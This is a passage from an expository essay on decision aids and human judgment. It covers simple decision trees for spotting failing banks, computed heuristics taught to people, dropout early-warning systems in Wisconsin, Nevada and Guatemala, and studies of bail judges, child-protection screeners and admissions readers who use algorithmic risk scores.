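| Tree without the wholesale-funding question | 87% | 63% |

If these rates applied to all 116 banks, the full tree would flag about 34 of the failures and 37 of the survivors. A flagged bank would have a 48% chance of failing, compared with 36% for the sample as a whole. That might help a supervisor decide where to look first, but it would be a poor reason to close a bank.

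The tree's first question alone does better than the whole tree if the two rates count equally. Using all four questions catches about three more failures but also raises about eleven more false alarms. A supervisor might accept the extra false alarms, since missing a large failure can cost far more than an unnecessary investigation.

The researchers compared trees with logistic regressions that used the same indicators. They fitted each method to a random 70% of the banks, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. A regression gives a probability of failure, so its hit rate depends on how high that probability must be before the supervisor flags a bank. The researchers therefore compared curves showing hit rates against false alarm rates. With four indicators, the regression did better than trees built by an algorithm but slightly worse than the tree built on economic intuition.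 When the wholesale funding indicator was left out, the algorithm's trees tended to beat the regression.

These differences are too small to settle much. Even with complete data, a test set would contain about 35 banks, including about 13 that failed, so one failed bank would change the hit rate by about eight percentage points. Repeating the split reduces the effect of which banks happen to be in the test set, but all the banks still come from a single crisis. The intuitive tree also had an advantage, because its designers knew how that crisis had unfolded and chose indicators that had done well in the full sample. They presented the tree as an illustration and did not claim that supervisors assessed banks this way.

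Comparing single indicators gives the clearest support for simplicity. The official capital ratio of the time gave safer assets less weight, while the leverage ratio counts all assets equally. At its best cutoff, the official ratio's hit rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by only about 22 percentage points, compared with 39 for the leverage ratio.

### Computing a heuristic and teaching it

The residents seem to have found a good way of deciding without anyone working it out for them. The cognitive scientist Falk Lieder and his colleagues instead use a computer to find a good heuristic for a task, then teach it to people. They score each strategy by

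score = expected value of the final choice − λ × expected number of steps

where λ is the cost of one step, such as asking an expert a question. Simon had objected that people can't balance the cost of search against its return unless they know what it will probably turn up. In Lieder's approach, the modeller estimates this in advance, the computer does the balancing, and the user learns only the resulting rule. Early programs could do this only for small problems, and Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, developed a faster method for larger ones.

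Heindrich and Lieder (2024), in *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects*, applied the idea to a decision that an Iranian financial institution had faced. It had to choose one of five projects. Six experts could each rate every project from 1 to 5 on six criteria, giving 180 possible ratings. In the researchers' version, each rating costs money and there is time for only five.

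For each rating it could request, their program estimates how likely the answer is to change which project looks best, how much better the new choice would be, and whether that is worth the fee. It requests the most valuable rating, updates its estimates and repeats the process until no rating is worth buying.

The resulting strategy is simple. The decision maker asks one particular reliable expert to rate a project on the most important criterion. If the rating is below 5, the decision maker asks the same expert about another project. If it is 5, the decision maker asks a second reliable expert and chooses the project if that rating is also 5. Otherwise, the decision maker moves on to another project, stopping once all five ratings are used. This is satisficing with a very high aspiration level, and it ignores five of the six criteria.

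The researchers tested a computer tutor on 301 people recruited online, who practised on ten problems and were then tested on ten more. During practice, one group got feedback from the tutor, another got random feedback and a third got none. In the test, 43% of the tutored group's requests matched the computed strategy, compared with 27% and 25% in the other groups. Performance was scored on a scale where requesting ratings at random scores 0 and the program scores 1.17. The tutored group averaged 0.33, a little over a quarter of the program's score, and the other groups were close to 0.

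The tutored group learned some parts of the strategy much better than others. They began with one of the most reliable experts in 73% of the test problems, compared with 43% for people without feedback. But when a project had a top rating, they correctly sought a second opinion only 11% of the time, compared with 7% for the group without feedback. Perhaps one top rating from a good expert seemed enough. The experiment had no group that only read a written description of the strategy, so it can't show whether people needed a tutor.

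The test problems also came from the same model that the program used to find its strategy. A real institution would have to estimate how reliable its experts are, and Heindrich and Lieder acknowledge that nobody knows how precise such estimates must be. They have not yet tested whether managers trained this way choose better real projects.

### The dispute with Kahneman and Tversky

Gigerenzer thinks that logic and probability theory, which Kahneman and Tversky used to identify errors, are often the wrong standards, because people need judgments that work in their surroundings. He also considers terms like "representativeness" too vague. Gigerenzer and Brighton consider it progress that researchers now write heuristics as exact models. The chest-pain tree gives a definite answer for every patient, so it can be shown to be wrong, whereas "people judge by resemblance" can be used to explain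 almost any answer after the fact.

In a 1996 reply, Kahneman and Tversky said that Gigerenzer had misrepresented their position. They had described heuristics as generally useful but sometimes leading to serious errors. They also rejected his claim that the errors largely disappear when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities. Their experiment with famous names supports them, since people only had to judge frequency by saying whether a list contained more men or more women.

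Other critics question how common these simple rules are. *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) disputes Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that most people use fast-and-frugal heuristics, and criticizes their reanalysis of the experimental data. This criticism matters more for a theory of how people decide than for the design of decision-support systems, because a designer can teach people a good rule they don't already use.

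The hospital case fits parts of both views. At first, the residents' decisions fell far short of the formula's best performance, as a researcher of biases might expect, although the hospital had encouraged doctors to put anyone with chest pain in the unit. Later they matched the formula without calculating anything, as Gigerenzer would expect, so they needed better cues more than a warning about their intuition.

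### Gaming and out-of-date thresholds

Unlike patients, who can't alter their ECGs, a bank can rearrange its balance sheet to avoid a red flag. A bank with $100 billion in assets and $4.2 billion in capital passes the tree's first question, and still passes after swapping its government bonds for risky loans. The second question makes it harder to avoid a red flag this way, because it gives riskier assets more weight.

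Aikman and colleagues reply that banks will try to game any rule, and that supervisors can spot this more easily when the rule is simple. They add that complicated rules lead banks and regulators to spend money on evasion and compliance checks. These arguments are reasonable, but they didn't test them in the study. They found that the leverage ratio predicted failure less well among American banks, which already had to meet a leverage limit, so an indicator can become less informative once banks have to manage it.

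Simple rules also need data. The tree has no weights to estimate, but its thresholds came from the same 116 banks. The best cutoff for the leverage ratio was 4.15% and the median bank had 4.16%, so a small change in the cutoff could change the flag for banks in the middle of the sample. A regression needs data for its weights as well as its cutoff, and it handles missing or extreme figures less well. These are good reasons to use a tree when records are scarce, but they weaken as records become more plentiful.

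In the same study's simulation of corporate loans, a complex model set a bank's capital using the last five years of defaults, and losses exceeded capital ten times as often as regulators intended. Under two simpler rules, losses never exceeded capital, but the bank had to hold about 50% more of it. With roughly 20 years of data, the complex model met the regulators' target. Setting a minimum for its estimates also helped, so a regulator can combine a model with a simple rule.

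A decision tree is simple to use, but someone has to choose its questions and keep them up to date. The residents could ignore 50 possible findings because other researchers had already tested all 57. Supervisors would have to revise the $177 billion threshold for wholesale funding as banks grew, since inflation alone would eventually push safe banks over it.

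## Dropout warnings for school administrators

A supervisor using the four-question tree needs at most four figures for each bank. A high-school principal may have attendance records, grades, test scores and disciplinary notes for a thousand pupils, and no time to read them. Ackoff (1967) argued in *Management Misinformation Systems* that most managers lack some information they should have, but suffer more from too much irrelevant information.

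Ackoff, an operations researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that he received 43 hours of unsolicited reading every week. He had also seen a company send its managers a stock report of about 600 pages every day. He wanted designers to work on filtering out irrelevant information and condensing the rest.

Managers can't easily tell the designer what to leave out. Ackoff observed that people who don't understand what causes a result ask for everything, to be safe. At one oil company, marketing managers named almost 70 variables that might affect a service station's sales. Researchers expanded the list by about half and produced a forecasting equation that used about 35 variables. Another team then predicted sales better using only traffic flow.

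Condensing information may also leave managers unable to question the result. Ackoff visited a company whose new computer system reordered many parts when they were at their maximum stock level, because it used that level as the reorder point. The system cost almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced. Simple questions exposed the fault, but the managers had felt too ignorant of computers to ask them.

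Simon put the argument in terms of attention in 1971, pointing out that most of the cost of information falls on the person who receives it, so the cost of a newspaper includes the time spent reading it (quoted in Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information Rich World*, 2018). *Information and Attention* quotes the design principle he drew from this, that a computer or a new office saves an organization's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out.

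Suppose a school has 500 ninth-graders and 8% of them are absent on an average day. A system that emails the principal about every absence sends 200 messages a week. One that sends a weekly list of the 15 pupils whose absences have passed a limit gives the principal much less to read. But deciding how to respond is still only semi-structured, since somebody has to find out why each pupil is missing school and what might help.

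### Why schools with plenty of data decide late

*School Management Information Systems* (Forrester, 2019) reviews the data American schools keep in these systems and what stops schools from using it. The systems hold attendance, grades, test scores, demographic details and records of special programmes, and some also cover budgets and staffing. Schools use them, for example, to place pupils in courses.

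Much of this information comes too late. State and national test results often arrive after pupils have moved up a grade, so teachers may not learn what a class didn't understand until they are already teaching the next one. Disruptions can delay publication further. Nevada normally releases school-level proficiency and absence figures in mid-September, but The Nevada Independent's *Nearly a third of Nevada schools improved their star rating last year* (2025) reported that a cyberattack had delayed them.

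Many districts also keep attendance, grades and test scores in separate databases that rarely share data. A pupil with nine absences, one failed course and one suspension may not worry any of the three people who each see only one of those facts.

Staff need training to understand the records, but in 2014 only 19 states required new teachers to show that they could interpret data. Some teachers also fear that reliance on data will reduce their autonomy or that officials will use the data to punish them. These fears give them a reason to avoid the system even when its figures are good.

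Forrester proposed a five-phase model for dealing with these obstacles:

1. **Identification.** The school maps how it works now, asks everyone concerned what they need, and agrees on which data to store.
2. **Design.** It builds or adapts a system with clear screens, current figures and reports that users can customise.
3. **Application.** It installs the system, trains staff to operate it and interpret its output, and checks how usable it is.
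4. **Decision.** Administrators choose among options, using data that reach them in time and in a useful form.
5. **Result.** The school collects feedback and uses it to improve the next round.

Drawing on descriptive decision theory, Forrester adds that whoever runs the system should allow for administrators' reliance on their own knowledge, values and beliefs.

Forrester did not test this conceptual proposal in a school. It doesn't specify which shortcuts a principal will take or how the screen should differ as a result, which is where the theory should matter most. Asking everyone what they need could also produce another list of 70 variables. Forrester cites the school district of Tacoma, Washington, which added predictive analysis to its records, and its graduation rate rose to 82.6% over six years. But graduation rates were rising across the country, and there is no comparison district.

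### A trial in 73 high schools

Early-warning systems filter and condense information, as Ackoff wanted. They use a few records, typically attendance, behaviour and course grades, to identify pupils who may not graduate. Studies in Chicago and Philadelphia made these indicators popular in 2007, and by 2014–15 about half of American high schools had an early-warning system.

Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017) ran a randomised trial of the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System, reported in *Getting students on track for graduation*. The system combines software with a seven-step routine, which REL Midwest describes in *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*. A school team agrees on its roles, runs the tool, reviews the data, interprets them, assigns pupils to some form of help, monitors their progress and then refines the process.

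The researchers randomly chose 37 high schools in three Midwestern states to start in 2014–15, while 36 others carried on as usual. The schools had 37,671 pupils in their first or second year. The table shows the results after one year.

| Share of pupils who | Schools with the system | Other schools | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of teaching time | 10% | 14% | Yes |
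| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Had a grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% | No |
| Received a suspension | 9% | 9% | No |
| Had too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% | No |

In an average-sized trial school, the first two differences come to about 21 fewer chronically absent pupils and 26 fewer who failed a course. Those are useful gains for a first year in which nearly all the schools carried out little of the seven-step routine.

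It is hard to say what produced the gains. Schools with the system were more likely to have a team for pupils at risk, but they did not review data more often or offer more kinds of help than the other schools. Perhaps the teams matched pupils to existing help more carefully. It is also unclear whether the gains lead to more diplomas, because absence and course failure predict dropping out without necessarily causing it, and the number of pupils short of credits did not change.

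A second trial strengthens the evidence for the absence result and weakens it for the course result. *An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in 41 high schools of a similar scheme, run by a half-time staff member. Fewer pupils became chronically absent, but average attendance, credits earned and course failures did not change significantly. One possible reason is that chronic absence has a cutoff, which is 18 missed days in a 180-day year. Staff who watch the list can improve the figure by getting a few pupils near the cutoff to attend for a few more days.

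The benefit may also not reach the pupils who need it most. Education Week (2024) describes a Harvard study of a large district where an early-warning system improved attendance, but not among low-income pupils, and only after pupils were already chronically absent. A warning can prompt a phone call home, but a call does little for a family without reliable transport to school.

### Red, yellow and green in Wisconsin

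Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System ran from 2012 to 2023, long enough to show which pupils graduated, which a one-year trial of pupils in their first two years can't do. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, family income, race and the size of the school, to estimate the chance of graduating on time. According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), schools received a list twice a year with green, yellow or red beside each name.

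Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. Applied to 1,000 pupils, their rounded rates look like this:

| Label | Pupils | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (high risk) | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Yellow (moderate risk) | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Green (low risk) | 830 | 805 | 25 |

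(The state's overall graduation rate is about 90%, so the last column is probably somewhat low.)

The labels sorted pupils well by risk. Pupils with a red label were about ten times as likely to fail to graduate as those with a green one. Still, most pupils with a red label graduated, and more than a third of all pupils who didn't graduate had a green label, because so many pupils were labelled green.

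The underlying scores understated pupils' chances of graduating, especially for White pupils. Among pupils whose actual chance was 80%, White pupils scored about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.6. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached these White pupils first, although both groups were equally at risk.

The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people on either side of a cutoff, to test whether a warning helped. Simply comparing red pupils with green ones would not have shown this, since the red pupils were more likely to drop out anyway. The state added a margin of about 0.03 to each score and gave a red label if the result was still below 0.785, so a pupil with a score of 0.754 was red and one with 0.756 was yellow. Two such pupils are nearly alike in every other way, so a sudden jump in graduation at the cutoff would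 be evidence that the label itself made a difference.

Pupils just on the red side of the cutoff were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate than those just on the yellow side. That would be a large effect, about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the cutoff to be included, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6 points. The estimated effect of a yellow label instead of a green one was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. The warnings may have helped a good deal or not at all. With about twice as many pupils near the cutoff, a 4.8-point difference would have been statistically significant.

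The method also measures only part of the system's value. If counsellors gave yellow and red pupils the same help, graduation would not jump at the cutoff even if the help worked. The comparison cannot show whether the system helps pupils with very low scores, who may need a different kind of help.

Perdomo and colleagues included only districts that logged in to the website at least once a year, as around two-thirds did, so neglect of the website does not explain the uncertain result. A better explanation may be that schools had little guidance on how to use the labels. The state advised them to attend to red pupils first but, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes, it gave no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did in response. In Simon's terms, the system helped with intelligence but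 left the design of a remedy to a counsellor who might have had neither time nor money for one.

### Warnings about schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed a score for each pupil. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, spending and average test scores. They used each model to pick the riskiest 11% of about 40,000 pupils. Of the pupils picked using the full model, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those picked using the school-level model.

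The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters. If extra help raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for every pupil who isn't already nearly certain to graduate, giving it to either group of 4,400 pupils produces about 220 more graduates.

This assumes that the help raises every pupil's chance of graduating by the same amount. If it instead worked for one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise fail to graduate, it would produce about 215 more graduates in the first group and 176 in the second, and the individual scores would be worth having. The help could also produce more graduates in the second group, whose pupils had better attendance and test scores and so may have been closer to graduating and easier to help. Nobody has measured which of these is true in Wisconsin.

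Looking at whole schools rather than individual pupils also gives the state more useful ways to respond. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools produce 10% of its dropouts, and over 90% of their pupils qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. Labelling a third of the pupils in such a school red doesn't give its counsellors any more hours. A state that sees the whole school as the problem can pay for smaller classes or more staff. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that data on whole schools or districts offer "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

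The drawback is that this approach overlooks struggling pupils in good schools. The argument also depends on Wisconsin's severe segregation, and the researchers warn against applying it to places like New York City.

Nevada has combined the two approaches since 2022 by tying funding to individual pupils' scores. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine-learning program that uses about 70 facts about each pupil to score their chance of graduating on time. The state counts the lowest-scoring fifth as at risk. In fiscal 2025, each at-risk pupil brought in an extra $3,294, unless they already qualified for special education or the higher English-learner payment.

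This gives every warning a definite consequence, though the school still has to decide how to spend the money. Planning is difficult because payments are based on the previous October's count, and many of the pupils on the list change from one year to the next. The count also can't be used to measure progress, since a fixed fifth of pupils would still be labelled at risk if every pupil in Nevada improved. A school can also lose money suddenly. In *Nevada asked AI which students need help. The answer caused an outcry*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, the principal of a charter school that serves many poor children said that the algorithm had sharply reduced the number identified as needing help.

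Even here, the individual scores partly identify schools. In 2023–24, 39% of at-risk pupils attended schools with the state's lowest rating of one star. Tanner and colleagues found that the extra support those schools receive had generally raised mathematics and English scores, particularly in Clark County, though at-risk pupils gained somewhat less than their classmates. This supports helping whole schools but does not test the individual scores. WestEd (2025) has since adapted early-warning methods to predict which schools will decline, using one year's data to forecast the next year's official ratings, though a forecast does not ensure that those schools get help sooner.

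### What a list of names adds

A trial in Guatemala comes closest to measuring the value of the prediction itself. Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman (2021), in *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention*, randomly divided 4,000 primary schools into four equal groups. One group received nothing. In the second, principals and sixth-grade teachers got a guide and half a day's training on how to keep pupils in school after sixth grade. The third group also got a list of the pupils most likely to drop out, and the fourth got the list and monthly reminders.

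Dropout fell by 1.3 percentage points across the three treated groups, from about 36%. At less than $3 per pupil, the programme was good value. But the effects in the three groups ranged from 1.1 to 1.5 points and were not statistically distinguishable. Adding the list to the training made no detectable difference, although with effects this small, the trial could have missed a modest one.

This is surprising, because the list seemed to give schools a lot of new information. The model behind it identified 82% of the pupils who went on to drop out, while the risk flags that school staff had to file identified fewer than 5%. However, each flag created extra paperwork, which gave teachers a reason not to report pupils they were worried about, so they may have known of many more at-risk pupils than they flagged. The training also recommended some steps that teachers can take with a whole class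 without the list, such as explaining how much more people earn if they stay in school.

An accurate list of pupils at risk of dropping out can add little for a counsellor who already knows them. In an invented example, a counsellor has 40 tutoring places and would fill them from memory, and a perfect list would change five of the names. If tutoring raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, and the five pupils who lose their places would have gained nothing from it, the list produces on average one more graduate every four years. For a counsellor who has just met 500 new ninth-graders, the list would change many more names and help more. In both cases, the list helps only if the tutoring works.

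Help that works on a large scale has been hard to find. *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment* (Dee, Gibbs and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more intensive response in two poor urban districts. The researchers identified 2,528 ninth-graders with at least two of six risk factors, such as poor attendance or failed courses, and used a random ordering of their names to offer places in the programme. It gave pupils who joined a full-time professional case manager and also offered tutoring, after-school activities, contact with families, and help with jobs and college.

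Overall, the offer had a small and statistically insignificant effect on graduation. The results varied widely. In one district, the effect was large and positive for one year's intake but negative for the next. In the successful year, pupils joined at the very start of ninth grade and participated more in tutoring. The pandemic complicates the comparison, but outcomes had begun to differ before it. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so it suggests but does not prove that prompt and consistent help matters.

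Ackoff recommended that organizations record each decision with its predicted outcome and later compare the prediction with what happened. A school could do this with one line for each pupil on its list, giving the label, whether staff were already worried, what they did and when they started. Wisconsin produced the labels for eleven years but kept no systematic record of the help that followed.

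## Risk scores for judges, child-protection screeners and admissions readers

A school counsellor can ignore a dropout warning without anyone noticing, but when a bail judge releases someone a system recommended detaining, the court's records show it. Researchers can therefore count a judge's overrides, the decisions that depart from the system's recommendation, and check how they turned out.

Bail judges, child-protection hotline staff and university admissions readers all use systems in which a model trained on past cases scores a file, and an official looks at the score and decides. Meehl found that formulas often predict better than officials do, so it isn't obvious why the official should have the last word. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) give the usual reason in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, which is that models combine recorded facts quickly and consistently,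 while people know the context and can use information missing from the training data.

Officials may also have to weigh values that a prediction does not cover. Lee and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges were lenient toward young defendants despite their high risk scores. Youth can make a new offence more likely and also be a reason for mercy, and a judge would still have to decide how to balance the two even with a more accurate score.

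### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

Psychologists had already described three biases in how people treat a computer's advice. One, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey demonstrated it in 2015 by asking people to forecast MBA students' performance from their admissions data. Participants could tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts and results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

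Algorithm appreciation is giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. In experiments published in 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore had people make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then revise them after receiving advice. People moved their estimates further toward the same advice if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, which may be why the result differs from Dietvorst's.

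Automation bias is following a computer when other available information shows that it is wrong. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task and gave some of them an imperfect automated aid. Students with the aid often missed events that it did not announce (omission errors), while students without it noticed nearly all of them. Students with the aid also followed wrong instructions from it that their instruments contradicted (commission errors).

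De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where someone could in principle find the right answer. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts, where every method is sometimes wrong. Risk scores are forecasts, so an official can't check one the way a pilot checks an altimeter.

### Bail judges who override the algorithm

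*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; journal version 2025) examines 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges were supposed to release most defendants while limiting "misconduct", defined as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. They could consider a defendant's circumstances only if these affected that risk. Few administrative decisions have such a narrow aim, which makes these unusually easy to evaluate.

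For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The highest arrest score produced a recommendation to detain, which judges received in about 16% of cases. The report also listed facts not used in the scores, such as homelessness, details of the charge and signs that the defendant might threaten a victim. Judges usually decided from the report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

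A judge might override a recommendation because she wants to release more people or because she thinks the score is wrong about this person. Only the second kind of override tests her ability to judge risk, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those released commit misconduct. If she had released the 80 with the lowest scores, 12 would have done so, so her choices added four cases. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but prefers a different cutoff would match its result.

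The judge jailed some of the 80 people with the lowest scores, so nobody knows what those people would have done if released. The researchers got around this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone, so their results show how defendants whom stricter judges would have detained behave when released. For example, if misconduct were 13% among people released by judges who release 80% of defendants, and 14% for judges who release 90%, a straight line through those points would give 15% for releasing everyone. The researchers drew a line like this for the defendants below each score cutoff to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at any judge's release rate.

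About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, with a wide 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 97%. But misconduct among released defendants was 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Since they released 83%, these figures imply that the rate would have been only about 9% among the people they detained, though this too is imprecise.

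The better judges did not override the algorithm more or less often than the others, and they used the facts in its formula in much the same way. They also had similar politics, legal training and years of experience, though former police officers were less likely to be among them. (Results for individual judges were too noisy to rank reliably, so the researchers compared those who very probably did worse than the algorithm with everyone else.)

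The two groups differed mainly in how they used facts outside the formula. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although these facts predicted little, and easier on those with aggravating factors, which predicted more. They set monetary bail more often, while the better judges more often required supervision or treatment for drugs and alcohol. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, addiction and money.

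The weaker judges also reacted to unrelated cases. After a hearing for someone accused of committing a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. This looks like the availability heuristic, in which one vivid case makes a rare event seem more common. Judges also get little of the feedback that reliable intuition requires, because a rearrested defendant usually goes before a different judge and a detained one can't show that release would have been safe.

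The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. This weakens the objection that the judges may have cared more about violence than about missed court dates. It is harder to answer the objection that an arrest depends on the police as well as the defendant. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, a model built on arrest records will predict the resulting arrests, and a judge who allows for this will look less accurate. The study also can't show whether the scores helped the judges, since all of them had the scores.

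A recommendation can change a decision without giving the judge any new information about risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%, probably because judges expected less blame if something went wrong. Scrutiny also affects whether judges follow recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Misconduct barely changed, so the extra compliance did more to protect the judges than the public.

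### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed child-protection staff false scores, an experiment researchers could not ethically have run. Staff at the county's hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 they began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which shows a score from 1 to 20. Its models use county records to predict whether the county will later remove a child from home and whether someone will report the child again. If the removal score is 18 or higher, a screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

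For some families, the system read zeros where the records contained other values, so it showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. Most errors were small, but some were large enough to matter.

| Reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | Investigated | Received services, if investigated |
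|---|---|---|
| Correct score was higher | Almost 60% | More than half |
| All others | About 30% | 15% |

The screeners investigated many families whose scores were too low, and the caseworkers who visited these families often agreed that they needed help. Families whose correct removal score was 18 or more were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the screener saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. The screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the families that the system had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, not much less than the 66% for all families with that mark.

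The screeners took some account of the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but the rate for families with a correct removal score of 18 or more rose from 58% to 71%. This pattern fits neither strong aversion to the tool nor strong automation bias.

The study of child-protection screeners by De-Arteaga and colleagues is good evidence that people can catch a data fault, but it doesn't show that they can tell when a correctly calculated forecast is wrong. The screeners had heard the call and could open the same records that the software had misread. They had also learned the job without a risk score, and the researchers wondered whether people hired later would be as ready to question the score.

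Lee and colleagues report a 2022 finding by Hao-Fei Cheng and others that the tool alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, but that screeners' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. After the county supplied updated data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reached the same main conclusion.

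*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which showing workers a risk score seems to have reduced racial disparities in their decisions. When workers could see the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children much less often, at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. Across all scores, the investigation rate for Black children fell by 13 percentage points, though this estimate is imprecise. Among children whom workers chose not to investigate, harm fell more for Black children than for white children, so the smaller gap in investigations did not come from leaving more Black children in danger.

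These findings are compatible because Cheng's group compared workers who had a tool with the tool alone, while the experiment compared workers who had a tool with workers who had none. A worker who tends to overestimate the risk in low-risk Black families can use a score to correct that tendency, and can also correct a score that is too high because a family has a long history with public agencies.

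### Two scores for the same applicant

The university in Lee and colleagues' study had stopped requiring admissions tests during the pandemic and was getting more applications. It gave its readers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on a model's estimate of the applicant's chance of admission. Readers saw the score beside the essays, recommendation letters and other materials, and could use it to decide which files to read first, but no applicant was automatically admitted or rejected because of a score.

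The researchers built two models in the same way, except that one was trained on a single earlier admissions cycle and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate, yet they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. Because neither score was known to be worse, the researchers could ethically show readers one of the two at random for each applicant, without telling them which model had produced it. The table covers the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed.

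| Model with the higher score | Applicants | Admitted if readers saw the higher score | Admitted if readers saw the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% |
| Second model | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% |

On average, seeing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be luck. If readers were anchoring on the number, the effect should have grown steadily with the gap between the two scores, but it did not. The researchers could rule out an average effect of much more than one percentage point. However, a one-point increase would improve these applicants' chances by about a quarter, so the experiment does not rule out an effect large enough to matter to a rejected applicant.

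It also can't show why the score mattered so little. Readers may have hardly looked at it, or they may have used it while discounting small differences. Admission rates rose with the displayed score, but the models were trained to predict admissions, so the rates would have risen in the same way if readers had never seen a score. Lee and colleagues nevertheless take the rise as a sign that the scores were meaningful inputs. A third group of applicants with no score displayed would have helped to settle whether readers used the scores.

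### Whether human review is a safeguard

Governments often respond to worries about a model by promising that a person will make the final decision. Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies in a 2022 article. He argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect, so the promise gives false assurance and helps agencies adopt flawed systems without fixing them. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment that supports his claim about oversight, in which people monitoring a system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

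The Allegheny screeners are the best counterexample, since they caught many serious errors. They could do so because the errors were factual and they had independent access to the facts. An agency that removed the records from the screen to save time would lose this protection, even though a person would still make the decision.

The bail study supports Green's view that the power to override does not guarantee good oversight, since most judges made predictions worse by using it. But the study complicates his wider argument, because the algorithm was more accurate than the people overseeing it. It also shows that human review can work for some people, since about a tenth of the judges improved on the algorithm. The better judges also tended to be fairer between white and non-white defendants.

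In admissions, the readers' judgment kept the arbitrary choice between two models from having much effect on who got in. But it would not necessarily have protected applicants from a fault both models shared. If past readers had undervalued applicants from poor schools, both models would have learned to do the same, and switching between their scores would not have revealed the bias.

Green proposed that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of human oversight works, and get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. A register of 409 AI systems that Canada's federal government published in November 2025 suggests that governments are far from doing this. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read every entry and found that about 86% of the systems were for government employees. The entries describe what the software can do and how much time it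 should save, but they rarely explain how staff learn to interpret its output or recognise its failures, and many don't mention uncertainty.

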